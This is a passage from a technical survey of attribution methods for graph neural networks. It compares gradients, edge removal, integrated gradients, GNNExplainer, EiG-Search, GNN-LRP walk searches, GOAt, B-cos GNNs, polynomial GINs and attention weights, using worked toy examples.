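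The methods also differ in how much computation they need. For a graph with 1,000 edges, the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and single removal takes 1,001 forward passes. Integrated gradients evaluate the slope at multiple values of $\alpha$, commonly 50, and take one forward and one backward pass for each.

### Results on the toy models

Toy A is a weighted sum, so its slope with respect to an edge's weight is the neighbour's feature, whatever the other weights are, and so all three methods give the same scores. The methods disagree on Toy B, whose output is $\min(1,\omega_1+\omega_2)$.

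| Model and edge | Gradient | Single removal | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy A, each red edge | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Toy A, blue edge | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Toy A, each grey edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy B, each edge | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With both edges of Toy B present, the weights sum to 2, past the point where the output stops rising, so the gradient for each edge is 0. Removing one edge leaves the output at 1, so each edge also gets a score of 0 under single removal. Integrated gradients start from the empty graph and average the slope for each edge as both weights rise together to 1. The slope is 1 until both weights reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each edge gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to the output, as completeness requires.

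The equal split depends on the path from the empty graph to the full one. If the first edge's weight rises to 1 before the second edge's weight starts to rise, the first edge gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0, which still add up to 1. Averaging over both orders gives each edge 0.5, which is its Shapley value, discussed in a later section.

*EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticises integrated gradients for this sensitivity to the path and for approximating the integral with a limited number of points. In Toy B, for example, with only five points, at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1 at two of them, so each edge scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8. Completeness makes this error easy to detect, because a user can compare the total with the actual change in output and add points if the two differ.

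An edge can also have a nonzero gradient even though the output is the same with and without it. The function $g(r)=\mathrm{ReLU}(r)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-\tfrac12)$ from the previous section is 0 with either no red neighbours or one. With one red neighbour, its slope at full edge weight is −1, so the edge looks like evidence against the prediction. Single removal gives 0. Integrated gradients also give 0, because the slope is +1 over the first half of the weight range and −1 over the second.

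Even on Toy A, the methods agree only if the output is the logit. If the output is the probability of "more red than blue", the scores are as follows.

| Edge in Toy A | Gradient | Single removal | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each red edge | +0.105 | +0.150 | +0.190 |
| Blue edge | −0.105 | −0.072 | −0.190 |
| Each grey edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one edge at a time now makes a red edge look twice as important as the blue one, even though the model still gives them weights of equal size. This happens because removing a red edge moves the probability toward 0.5, where it changes quickly, while removing the blue edge moves it toward 1, where it changes slowly.

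### Edges that carry several messages

A GNN can be linear in its node features and still be nonlinear in its edge weights, because a deep network uses the same edge more than once. Take the path $a$–$b$–$c$ and a two-layer model that only sums the states of a node's neighbours, with no messages from nodes to themselves. Let $a$ and $c$ have feature 1. If edge $a$–$b$ has weight $s$ and edge $b$–$c$ has weight $t$, the output at $c$ is

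$$z_c=t\,(s+t)=st+t^2,$$

which is 2 on the original graph. Edge $b$–$c$ appears twice in the second term because the feature of $c$ travels to $b$ and back.

| Edge | Gradient | Single removal | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $b$–$c$ | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the integrated gradients add up to the output. The gradient for edge $b$–$c$ is larger than the output because a small change in the edge's weight affects two messages on the same walk.

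This difference between the gradient and removal disappears if each message has its own weight. He, Mishne and colleagues prove this for a linear GNN with sum aggregation and no bias terms. Let $\omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ be the weight of the message from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$, and let $z_v$ be the logit for node $v$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}}=\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell-1)}}\cdot h_i^{(\ell-1)},$$

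and the sum of these scores over all messages in one layer is $z_v$. The three factors are the effect of node $j$'s new state on the output, the effect of node $i$'s old state on node $j$, and the old state itself.

The proof writes the logit as a sum over walks. Each walk has one message per layer, so no term contains two weights from the same layer, and the logit is linear in the weights of any one layer. The gradient with respect to a message's weight therefore equals the drop in the logit from removing that message. Removing several messages from the same layer lowers the logit by the sum of their gradients. The same decomposition also gives an exact search for the highest-scoring walk, which the next section covers with the other walk methods.

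In the path example, the first-layer messages $a\to b$ and $c\to b$ each score 1, and the second-layer message $b\to c$ scores 2. Each layer's scores add up to the output. The two scores for edge $b$–$c$ sum to 3, the same as its gradient on the input graph, but removing the edge from the model lowers the output by only 2. Each layer score is therefore the exact effect of removing a single message, but the sum of an edge's scores overstates the effect of deleting the edge.

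Real networks have nonlinearities, usually ReLU, which the proof doesn't cover. He, Mishne and colleagues extend the result to an average case by assuming that every ReLU unit is active independently with the same probability. Under that assumption, the expected output of the network is proportional to that of the linear network with the same weights. This assumption is strong, because whether a unit is active depends on its input, and nearby units often receive related inputs. The experiments on the four-layer Infection model provide more direct support, since scoring individual messages by gradient and by removal gave very similar results in every layer.

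### When learned masks follow the gradient

He, Mishne and colleagues also give two results for binary classifiers that connect gradients to GNNExplainer.

The narrower result is that, for a single linear layer with sum aggregation, the subgraph that optimizes GNNExplainer's objective contains exactly the edges whose neighbours add a positive amount to the logit. In Toy A, these are the three red edges. Each edge contributes independently of the others, so adding a positive edge always raises the probability of the predicted class and adding a negative one always lowers it.

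Their more general result covers networks with several layers and nonlinearities. If the derivative of the logit with respect to one edge's weight is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, the best weight is 1, and if it is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. In the first case the logit always rises with the weight, so both the logit and the probability of the predicted class are highest at 1.

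This argument applies to one edge at a time, so it does not cover Toy B, where the second edge's derivative is 0 everywhere when the first edge has weight 1. A rule that keeps edges with positive gradients keeps neither edge, but GNNExplainer keeps at least one if the optimisation converges.

The size penalty adds a further condition. For a model that gives the predicted class probability $p$ on the current weighted graph, the cross-entropy falls by $(1-p)$ times the logit's derivative as the weight rises. Leaving the entropy penalty aside, a weight rises only if

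$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial\omega_e}>\frac{\alpha}{1-p}.$$

At the default $\alpha=0.005$, the derivative must exceed 0.04 if $p$ is 0.88, and 0.5 if $p$ is 0.99. For very confident predictions, the penalty can therefore discard edges with clearly positive gradients.

To test how closely masks follow gradients, He, Mishne and colleagues defined a baseline called Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. They compared it with GNNExplainer's masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional. When no score is negative, it is 0 only if no edge has a nonzero score in both lists.

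| Task | Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients | 0.998 |
| Red or blue | Difference of the two classes' masks, and signed gradients | 0.974 |
| Red, blue or green | GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients | 0.998 |
| Infection | GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients | 0.847 |

In the three-colour task, edges to neighbours of other colours no longer had negative gradients, because the model could learn evidence for each class separately. Reversing the target class to find negative evidence therefore works only when there are two classes.

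The Infection result is harder to interpret than the others. For that model, the paper gives 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.003, which by the estimate in the previous section lets a weight move from 0.5 only to between 0.43 and 0.57, whereas the red-and-blue masks had time to converge. If half the edges have positive gradients, a mask that moved every weight in the right direction would have a similarity of about 0.80 to Positive Gradients, and a mask with equal weights would have 0.71. The Infection model's value of 0.847 may therefore reflect the short run as much as any disagreement about signs, and we can't tell from it how many edges moved the right way.

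He, Mishne and colleagues repeated the comparison on GCN, GATv2 and GIN models with one to five layers, trained on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets. Masks again resembled Positive Gradients, with a similarity of 0.957 in one example from Cora. The researchers suggest that this resemblance may explain why plain gradients sometimes outperform GNNExplainer on real data. A converged mask gives a weight of 1 both to an edge with a gradient of 0.1 and to one with a gradient of 10, so it doesn't show which gradient is larger.

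The theory explains this resemblance only where the derivative keeps its sign. According to the sign-change counts in the previous section, this condition holds for most edges in node classification but almost none in graph classification. The proposition therefore does not explain the similarity measured on the graph-classification models.

For those cases, He, Mishne and colleagues suggest that the penalties push the weights toward 0 or 1, so GNNExplainer may still keep the edges whose gradients are positive at full weight. This is plausible for a run that converges, but the optimisation starts near 0.5, where the derivative may have the opposite sign from the derivative at full weight. The slope of the function $g$ above is +1 just below 0.5 and −1 everywhere above it, so the direction of the first step depends on the random starting weight.

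### EiG-Search: removal followed by a search

EiG-Search is a method in two stages. It scores the edges, then looks for the best explanation subgraph among those made of the top-scoring edges. For a set of edges $T$, Lu and colleagues define a score that they call a linear gradient:

$$s(T)=\frac{f(G)-f(G\setminus T)}{|A-A^{T}|},$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $A^T$ is the same matrix with the edges in $T$ set to 0. The denominator measures how far apart the two matrices are. In the algorithm, $T$ is always a single edge, so in an unweighted graph the denominator is the same for every edge and has no influence on the ranking. He, Mishne and colleagues prove that the score is then equal to single removal, for any GNN.

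In an undirected graph, Lu and colleagues remove both arcs of an edge together, which can give a different result from removing them separately. In the linear path example, removing $b\to c$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $c\to b$ lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by only 2, because the message from $c$ has to use both arcs to return to $c$. Joint removal measures the effect of the undirected edge more directly.

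The search stage starts with the two highest-scoring edges and adds one edge at a time in order of score, stopping one edge short of the full graph. It returns the subgraph with the highest $\mathrm{Fid}^+-\mathrm{Fid}^-$, so the size of the explanation can differ between graphs. Lu and colleagues give the example of a molecule with one NO₂ group and another with two. A fixed percentage of edges would be unlikely to suit both. They describe the method as linear in the number of edges. The number of model evaluations is linear, but each evaluation takes longer on a larger graph, so the total running time grows faster than linearly.

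EiG-Search is still fast enough to be practical for small molecules. On the Mutagenicity dataset with a GCN, it took 0.14 seconds per graph on average, compared with 1.44 seconds for GNNExplainer and 420 seconds for SubgraphX. PGExplainer took 0.03 seconds, but first needed 977 seconds of training.

Lu and colleagues argue that their score avoids saturation, the problem of a gradient falling to zero once the output has stopped responding to small changes. Removal does detect an edge whose effect appears only after a larger change. But it fails in the same way as the gradient when another edge can replace the one removed. If the node in Toy B has four grey neighbours as well as its two red ones, all six edges score 0, so the search stage goes through them in an arbitrary order. If that order is grey, red, grey, grey, red, grey, the smallest prefix with the best fidelity has five edges, three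 of them irrelevant. If a red edge comes last, no subgraph that the search tries contains both red edges.

EiG-Search had higher overall fidelity than all the other methods on BA-2Motifs, Mutag, Mutagenicity and NCI1, another set of molecules. Part of this advantage arises because the search directly maximises the quantity that the test measures. Lu and colleagues therefore gave the same search to five other methods. All five improved, but EiG-Search remained ahead on the three datasets used for this comparison. This is better evidence for ranking edges by single removal, though the deletion half of the fidelity measure still resembles the score because both measure the effect of removing edges.

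Integrated gradients did consistently worse than removal in this comparison, and slightly worse than Grad-CAM and a method based on feature gradients. Lu and colleagues used 50 points on the straight path, and suggest that this path may be unsuitable and that treating the two arcs of an edge separately may also worsen the results. The second explanation applies only if the program ranks the arcs without combining them, because when both arcs have the same weight along the path, the chain rule makes their scores add up to the score of the undirected edge. Grad-CAM and the feature-gradient method built subgraphs from nodes instead of edges, so their small lead over integrated gradients also reflects this difference.

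The paper's planted-edge results look more decisive, but the gap between the methods combines a change of explainer with a change of model. EiG-Search's edge scores had an AUROC of 0.999 on BA-Shapes, 0.996 on BA-Community and 0.947 on Tree-Grid, compared with 0.882, 0.750 and 0.612 for plain gradients. Lu and colleagues took the gradient figures from earlier papers and computed the EiG-Search figures on newly trained GIN models.

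### Edge scores made from node scores

Several gradient methods score nodes, and a user has to convert the results before comparing them with edge scores. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature and adds the products:

$$s(v)=\sum_k x_{v,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{v,k}}.$$

Grad-CAM computes a similar product from the hidden states just before the classifier. As Lu and colleagues point out, GNNs usually have hidden states for nodes but not for edges, so Grad-CAM cannot score edges directly.

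One way to convert node scores into a subgraph is to keep the highest-scoring nodes and all edges among them. If three nodes form a triangle, this method can't select two of its edges without the third. Lu and colleagues prove that the method can't select some subgraphs whenever the graph contains a cycle. It can also return isolated nodes, which have no edges to inspect.

Another conversion adds the scores of an edge's two endpoints. Applied to gradient times input, it gives the correct edge scores for Toy A, because the central node has feature 0 and each neighbour has only one edge. If we add an edge between two of the red neighbours, a one-layer model classifying the central node never uses it, so its gradient and removal score are both 0. But its endpoints each score 1, so the conversion gives it a score of 2, higher than any edge the model does use. This happens because node scores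 show which nodes have influential features, but not which edges carried those features to the prediction.

A conversion of this kind is behind the attribution results in Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, a benchmark that compares twelve graph-learning methods on several aspects of reliability. The score of an edge between $u$ and $v$ is

$$S_{uv}=\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\right\|+\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\right\|,$$

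where the bars denote the length of the gradient vector. This is a gradient with respect to node features, not edge weights. It has no sign, and it omits the multiplication by the features themselves. In Toy A, the derivative with respect to every neighbour's feature is 1, whether the neighbour is red, blue or grey. All six edges therefore tie, and the score does no better than chance even though the model is as simple as possible.

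Guo and colleagues applied this score to eight of the twelve methods on eight node-classification datasets. For each test node, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of edges within two steps and computed the characterisation score, which combines the deletion and keep-only tests. They then subtracted the characterisation score for randomly chosen edges and multiplied the difference by 100 to get the lift. A lift of 0 means the gradient scores did no better than random ones.

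GFT had an average lift of 31.3, GraphSAGE 27.2 and GIT 24.3, while the other five models averaged 14.0 or less. GFT and GIT are graph foundation models, which developers pretrain on many graphs and then adapt to a particular task. GraphSAGE is an ordinary GNN that combines a node's state with a summary of its neighbours. Some of the smaller lifts were uncertain. For GCN on the Citeseer citation network, the lift was 5.4, with a standard deviation of 5.7 over five training runs.

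Guo and colleagues conclude that an available explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. The results support this for the score they tested, but they don't show that true edge gradients would do as badly. A low lift also doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is wrong. If a model classifies a paper mainly from the paper's own text, its output will change little whichever tenth of the edges is removed, so even an accurate edge score will have a small lift. Scoring edges in the same models by removing them one at a time would help to distinguish a poor ranking from a model that makes little use of its edges, but the benchmark compares the feature gradients only with random edges.

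## Scores for walks through the network: GNN-LRP and related methods

In a two-layer GNN, information from two steps away reaches the prediction only if both edges along the way carry a message. Edge scores don't show which edges work together like this, so several methods score whole walks, each made up of one message per layer.

### Routes that edge scores hide

Take a linear network with $L$ layers that sums over neighbours and has no bias terms. Multiplying out the layers gives one term for each walk that ends at node $v$:

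$$z_v=\sum_{j_0\to j_1\to\cdots\to j_L=v}\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega_{j_{\ell-1}j_\ell}\Big)\,W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}x_{j_0}.$$

The product of edge weights is 1 if every edge on the walk is present and 0 if any is missing. The previous section used the sum over walks to link gradients with removal, and its terms can also serve as an explanation.

Suppose a two-layer network of this kind has all its weights equal to 1 and no messages from nodes to themselves. In a directed graph, node $v$ receives messages from $p$ and $q$. Node $p$ receives messages from $a$, which has feature 3, and $d$, which has feature −1. Node $q$ receives messages from $b$ and $c$, which both have feature 2. The four walks $a\to p\to v$, $d\to p\to v$, $b\to q\to v$ and $c\to q\to v$ contribute 3, −1, 2 and 2, so the logit is 6. There are several ways to turn these walk scores into edge scores.

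| Edge | Sum of its walks | Equal share of each walk | Its best walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q\to v$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $a\to p$ | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| $p\to v$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $b\to q$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $c\to q$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $d\to p$ | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

In this example, the first column of scores matches both the edge gradients and the single-removal scores, and the second matches integrated gradients. All three methods rank $q\to v$ and $a\to p$ highest, but these two edges share no node. A graph with only those two edges has a logit of 0, while one with only $a\to p$ and $p\to v$ has a logit of 3. The edge $p\to v$ ranks lower because it also carries the negative message from $d$.

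Scoring each edge by its best walk ranks the strongest route first. However, these scores total 11, so they don't add up to the logit, unlike the equal shares, which total 6.

### The GNN-LRP rule

Real networks have nonlinearities, so their outputs don't split into walks as simply. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an existing method that passes a network's output backwards from layer to layer. At each step, every neuron (one entry of a node's state) divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed.

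For a GCN, let $k$ be a neuron of node $K$ and $j$ a neuron of its neighbour $J$ in the layer below. Then

$$R_{jK\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{k\ldots},\qquad w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w).$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's value, $w_{jk}$ is the learned weight between the two neurons, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight the GCN gives to the message from $J$ to $K$. The dots stand for the rest of the walk, up to the output. To score one walk, the method starts with the logit and applies the rule once per layer, each time keeping only the share that goes to the next node on the walk. The walk's score is the sum of the relevance of the first node's features.

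In the example above, the method starts with a relevance of 6 at $v$. Node $p$ supplied 2 of the 6, so it receives 2. The total of 2 at $p$ is the sum of 3 from $a$ and −1 from $d$, so the walk from $a$ receives $\tfrac32\cdot 2=3$ and the walk from $d$ receives −1. These are the same scores as before.

The setting $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive connections. Suppose $a$ has the features $(3,0)$ and $d$ has $(0,1)$, and the first layer's weights are +1 and −1, so $p$ still receives $3-1=2$. With $\gamma=1$, the weights in the rule become 2 and −1, and the two contributions become 6 and −1, which sum to 5. The walks from $a$ and $d$ then score 2.4 and −0.4. These scores still add up to 2 but cancel less. However, 2.4 no longer equals the effect of removing $a\to p$, which lowers the logit by 3 in the linear network, or by 2 if $p$ has a ReLU.

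With $\gamma=0$, the rule reduces to a repeated version of gradient times input, which Schnake and colleagues call GNN-GI and use as a baseline. They prefer a positive $\gamma$ because gradients become noisy in deep networks.

They justify the decomposition with a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, only the terms of order $L$ remain, and each belongs to a collection of $L$ edges. The earlier path $a$–$b$–$c$, with edge weights $s$ and $t$, had the output $st+t^2$. The term $st$ belongs to the pair of edges, and $t^2$ belongs to edge $b$–$c$ used twice. With biases, the GNN-GI scores no longer sum exactly to the output. According to Schnake and colleagues, LRP preserves the total better when the biases are negative.

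### What walk scores showed

Schnake and colleagues used a two-layer GCN to classify the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. The walk scores linked "boring pictures" to negative sentiment and "best movies" to positive sentiment. They also revealed a flaw in the model, which in one sentence treated the name Hugh Grant as positive evidence and Sandra Bullock as negative.

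They also compared methods by adding nodes to a graph or removing them in an order based on each method's scores. A good order raises the output quickly when nodes are added and changes it as little as possible when they are removed. GNN-LRP came first, or tied with GNN-GI, in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven models. GNNExplainer was slightly ahead in the remaining comparison, on the sentiment model.

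GNN-LRP often beat GNNExplainer by only a small margin. In the adding test on a synthetic GCN, GNN-LRP scored 2.72, GNNExplainer 2.65 and a random order 0.75. The test depends on estimating the contribution of whole subgraphs, which suits a method that scores combinations of edges. It doesn't measure whether edge scores made from the walks would rank single edges better.

### Adding up walks without listing them

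GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If every node has four neighbours and also sends a message to itself, 25 walks end at each node in a two-layer network and 625 in a four-layer network. For graph classification, the total includes the walks ending at every node.

To find how much a subgraph contributed, a user needs only the sum of the scores for the walks that stay inside it. In the example, a program can list the four walks and add $3-1+2+2$, or it can add $3-1$ at $p$ and $2+2$ at $q$, then add the two results at $v$. The second approach never lists a walk and needs only one sweep through the layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to GNN-LRP in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*. Their method, sGNN-LRP, reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial.

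In a linear network without biases and with $\gamma=0$, a subgraph's relevance equals the logit it produces on its own. This is 3 for the subgraph with edges $a\to p$ and $p\to v$, and 0 for the one with $a\to p$ and $q\to v$. The two quantities can differ when $\gamma$ is positive. In the earlier example with $\gamma=1$, the walk $a\to p\to v$ scores 2.4, although its two edges alone still produce a logit of 3. They can also differ in a ReLU network, because GNN-LRP calculates every share from the neuron values in the full graph, and removing the other edges changes those values.

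### Searching for the best walks

A user may instead want the few walks with the highest scores. If each message had a single nonnegative weight, the sweep could find them by working backwards from the output, taking a maximum wherever it now takes a sum and storing the best continuation for each node. However, a node's state has many neurons, and a walk's score adds up contributions through all of them, so the best continuation can depend on where the walk began.

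Suppose that, after the first layer of a three-layer network, node $u$ has the state $(5,3)$. Five neighbours each added 1 to the first neuron, and a sixth added 3 to the second. A ReLU blocks the second neuron on the route from $u$ through node $x$, and the first neuron on the route through $y$. The highest-scoring walk goes from the sixth neighbour through $y$, with a score of 3. Walks from the other five neighbours each score 1 through $x$ and 0 through $y$.

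*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) proposed an approximate search called AMP-ave. For each node, it adds up the relevance of all neurons along each possible continuation and keeps the continuation with the largest total. In the example, the totals are 5 for $x$ and 3 for $y$, so it keeps $x$ and can return only a walk that scores 1. The approximation works when a node's neighbours contribute to its neurons in similar proportions, but in the example they contribute to different neurons.

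The same paper gives an exact search, EMP-neu, for the strongest routes through individual neurons. These routes may not follow the strongest walk between nodes, because that walk's score can be the sum of many weak routes through neurons. To find more than one walk, both methods group the remaining walks by the layer at which they first leave the best one, then search each group.

Xiong and colleagues compared AMP-ave with an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four datasets. Its accuracy was generally good when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2 and low when $\gamma$ was 0. On the small graphs of BA-2Motifs, AMP-ave took 0.003 seconds to find the best walk, compared with 15.9 seconds for scoring every walk. On a graph of 1,000 nodes with a four-layer model, it took 0.14 seconds for one walk and 86 seconds for 1,000 walks. They estimated that an exhaustive search of that graph would take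 more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

The larger graph came from a simulated epidemic in which infected people passed on the disease with probability 0.6 at each of four steps. The model predicted who would be infected at the end with 82.5% accuracy, close to the 83.1% achievable with full knowledge of the simulation. The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection 94.2% of the time. Walks assembled from the edges with the highest integrated-gradients scores did clearly worse, which supports scoring walks directly.

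He, Mishne and colleagues proposed another search, based on the fact that the computation graph has no cycles. A standard algorithm can find the longest path in such a graph by visiting the nodes in order, and here the length of a path is its relevance. Their version works backwards from the prediction:

1. For each node in the current layer, take the gradient of the output along the best route found so far from that node.
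2. Extend that gradient to each neighbour in the layer below, and multiply it by the neighbour's state to get a score.
3. For each neighbour, keep the continuation with the highest score.
4. At the input layer, choose the starting node with the highest score and follow the stored continuations to the output.

The running time grows with the number of edges rather than the number of node pairs, which makes it much shorter for sparse graphs. He, Mishne and colleagues point out that AMP-ave can be just as fast.

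They also present their search as exact, but the example with node $u$ contradicts this. Step 2 multiplies each gradient by the whole state $(5,3)$, giving 5 for $x$ and 3 for $y$. The search keeps $x$ and misses the best walk, just as AMP-ave does. An exact search would have to store both continuations until the walk's starting node was known. The claim holds if each node has only one neuron and no contribution is negative.

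On the Infection task, the new search recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Average running times were almost the same, at 8.12 and 8.18 seconds. The difference is real on that task, but the comparison used plain gradients ($\gamma=0$), the setting in which Xiong and colleagues had found AMP-ave unreliable. Recovering the true path also doesn't establish that either search found the model's highest-scoring walk.

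The size of the gap is also hard to explain from the formulas. With $\gamma=0$ and no biases, the relevance of a neuron is its value times the gradient, so AMP-ave's total for a continuation equals the score in step 2. The gap may come from bias terms in the trained model or from details of the two programs.

### GOAt: dividing each product among its factors

Graph Output Attribution (GOAt), another method by Lu and colleagues, starts from the same expansion but scores single components. It writes the network's output as a sum of products. Each product contains an input feature, one adjacency entry per layer, one learned weight per layer, and factors for how strongly each neuron on the route responded. GOAt divides each product equally among its distinct factors. An edge's score is the sum of its shares.

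In the four-walk example, if we ignore the weights, which are all 1, each product has three factors, a feature and two edges. The walk worth 3 contributes 1 to its feature and 1 to each edge. Each edge's score is then a third of the total value of the walks that use it, so $q\to v$ and $a\to p$ still rank highest and the scores still don't show the route. The edges receive 4 of the 6 units of output, and the features receive the other 2.

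He, Mishne and colleagues prove that each product is the GNN-GI score of a route through individual neurons. They conclude that LRP algorithms, including the walk searches, could compute GOAt, which otherwise requires careful derivations for each architecture. But GOAt adds up all the walks, so a search for the best ones can only approximate it. The summing sweep of sGNN-LRP looks like a better fit. The proof also leaves out GOAt's corrections for biases and for the dependence of each neuron's response on other components.

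### Changing the model to make the decomposition exact

Two papers from 2026 change the network so that its output splits exactly into contributions from node features, rather than from edges or walks.

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual linear map and ReLU with a transform that responds most strongly when the input points in the same direction as the weights. For a weight vector $\hat w_j$ of length 1, the output is

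$$f_j(x)=|\cos(x,\hat w_j)|^{B-1}\;\hat w_j^{\top}x,$$

where $B\ge 1$ controls how closely the two must align. For any given input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so each layer acts as a linear map. With sum aggregation, the whole network then multiplies out into one contribution per feature and node, which a program can obtain in a single forward and backward pass.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Let $B=2$, $\hat w=(1,0)$ and $x=(3,4)$. The cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8, which is credited entirely to the first feature. Setting the second feature to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input then aligns perfectly with the weights. ReLU networks without biases also multiply out exactly, as the bags of edges in GNN-LRP do. Groß and colleagues argue that the advantage of their design is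 that its weights align with the input patterns the network has learned to detect.

On synthetic and chemical datasets where the correct nodes are known, explanations from B-cos models matched those nodes better than GNNExplainer and integrated gradients did on ordinary GINs. They also ran orders of magnitude faster than methods that optimise a mask. Groß and colleagues report small losses in predictive accuracy. Because the competing explainers were applied to a different network, we can't tell whether the B-cos explanations are better or the B-cos model just relies more on the expected nodes.

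Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, remove the approximation error from integrated gradients. Their framework, APEX, uses a modified GIN called PolyGIN, which replaces ReLU with

$$\sigma(z)=z+\theta z^2,$$

where $\theta$ is learned. It also replaces the usual normalisation with a learned scaling. Each block can double the degree of the polynomial, so a network with $L$ blocks has degree at most $2^L$ in its input features, and its derivative has degree at most $2^L-1$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a rule for choosing and weighting the points of a numerical integral, is exact for such a derivative with $2^{L-1}$ points.

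With one block, a single point is enough. For $f(x)=x+x^2$, the slope halfway between 0 and 2 is 3, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $6=f(2)$. The four-block networks in the experiments needed eight points, compared with the 50 that the paper uses for ordinary integrated gradients, and the remaining error was about the size of rounding error. Ten blocks would need 512 points, and repeated squaring can make the numbers in a deep network grow very large.

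| Dataset | GIN accuracy (%) | PolyGIN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29 | 96.43 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90 | 89.85 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62 | 84.34 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 90.95 | 90.23 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78 | 80.98 |

PolyGIN lost less than one percentage point on four datasets and gained slightly on BACE. It needed longer training on three of them, including Mutagenicity, where it took 800 passes through the data instead of 100.

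Feng and colleagues do not score edges, but the same idea would extend to them because PolyGIN is also a polynomial in its edge weights. With four blocks, its degree is at most 30, so 15 points would give exact integrated gradients for every edge.

The guarantee covers logits but not probabilities, and it fails for networks with ReLU, attention or batch normalisation. B-cos GNNs also require their own kind of layer. A bank that already uses a ReLU network to flag accounts would have to train a replacement, and the exact scores would describe the replacement rather than the original. Even if the two networks were equally accurate, they might flag the same account because of different transfers.

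## Attention weights as edge scores

Some GNNs compute a number for every edge as part of their ordinary predictions. In a graph attention network (GAT), these numbers are the attention weights, which can be read off without optimisation, gradients or changes to the model. Researchers have often used them as edge scores, mostly as a baseline for other explainers.

### What a weight measures

In the GAT formula given earlier, a softmax turns the coefficients $e_{ij}$ into the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Veličković and colleagues described the coefficients as indicating the importance of one node's features to another. They suggested that analysing the learned weights might make the model easier to interpret, as it had in machine translation. They also drew the Cora network with thicker lines for edges with larger weights, but left interpreting those lines to future work.

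An edge with a large weight can still have a small effect, because the layer multiplies the weight by the content of the message. In the earlier GAT example with six coloured neighbours, each red neighbour gets twice the weight of any other, and the output is about 0.56.

| Edge | Attention weight | Contribution to the output | Drop in output when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each red edge | 0.222 | +0.222 | +0.127 |
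| Blue edge | 0.111 | −0.111 | −0.194 |
| Each grey edge | 0.111 | 0 | −0.069 |

The blue edge has the largest effect when deleted, but it has the same attention weight as a grey edge, whose message is all zeros. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that an edge counted against the prediction. They also don't show the small effect that a grey edge has by rescaling the other messages.

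Weights at different nodes are also hard to compare. Since they add up to 1 at each node, the average weight is 0.5 at a node with two incoming messages and 0.05 at a node with twenty. An edge can therefore have a high weight simply because it leads to a node with few neighbours.

Another problem is that each edge has many weights. GATs usually have several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with their own learned parameters. The Cora model of Veličković and colleagues has eight heads in its first layer and one in its second, so an undirected edge has 18 weights, nine in each direction. Some of them may matter very little to the prediction. If a message to a node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but that node's state has a weight of 0.1 in the target node's second-layer update, the message's combined weight along that route is 0.09.

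### The debate over language models

Researchers on language models debated whether attention weights explain predictions before the question received much study in GNNs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that, across a range of language tasks, the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

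In the example above, the output would still be 0.56 if each red neighbour had a weight of 0.185, each grey one 0.222 and the blue one practically 0. The grey edges would then rank highest. A user who sees only the output can't tell which set of weights produced it.

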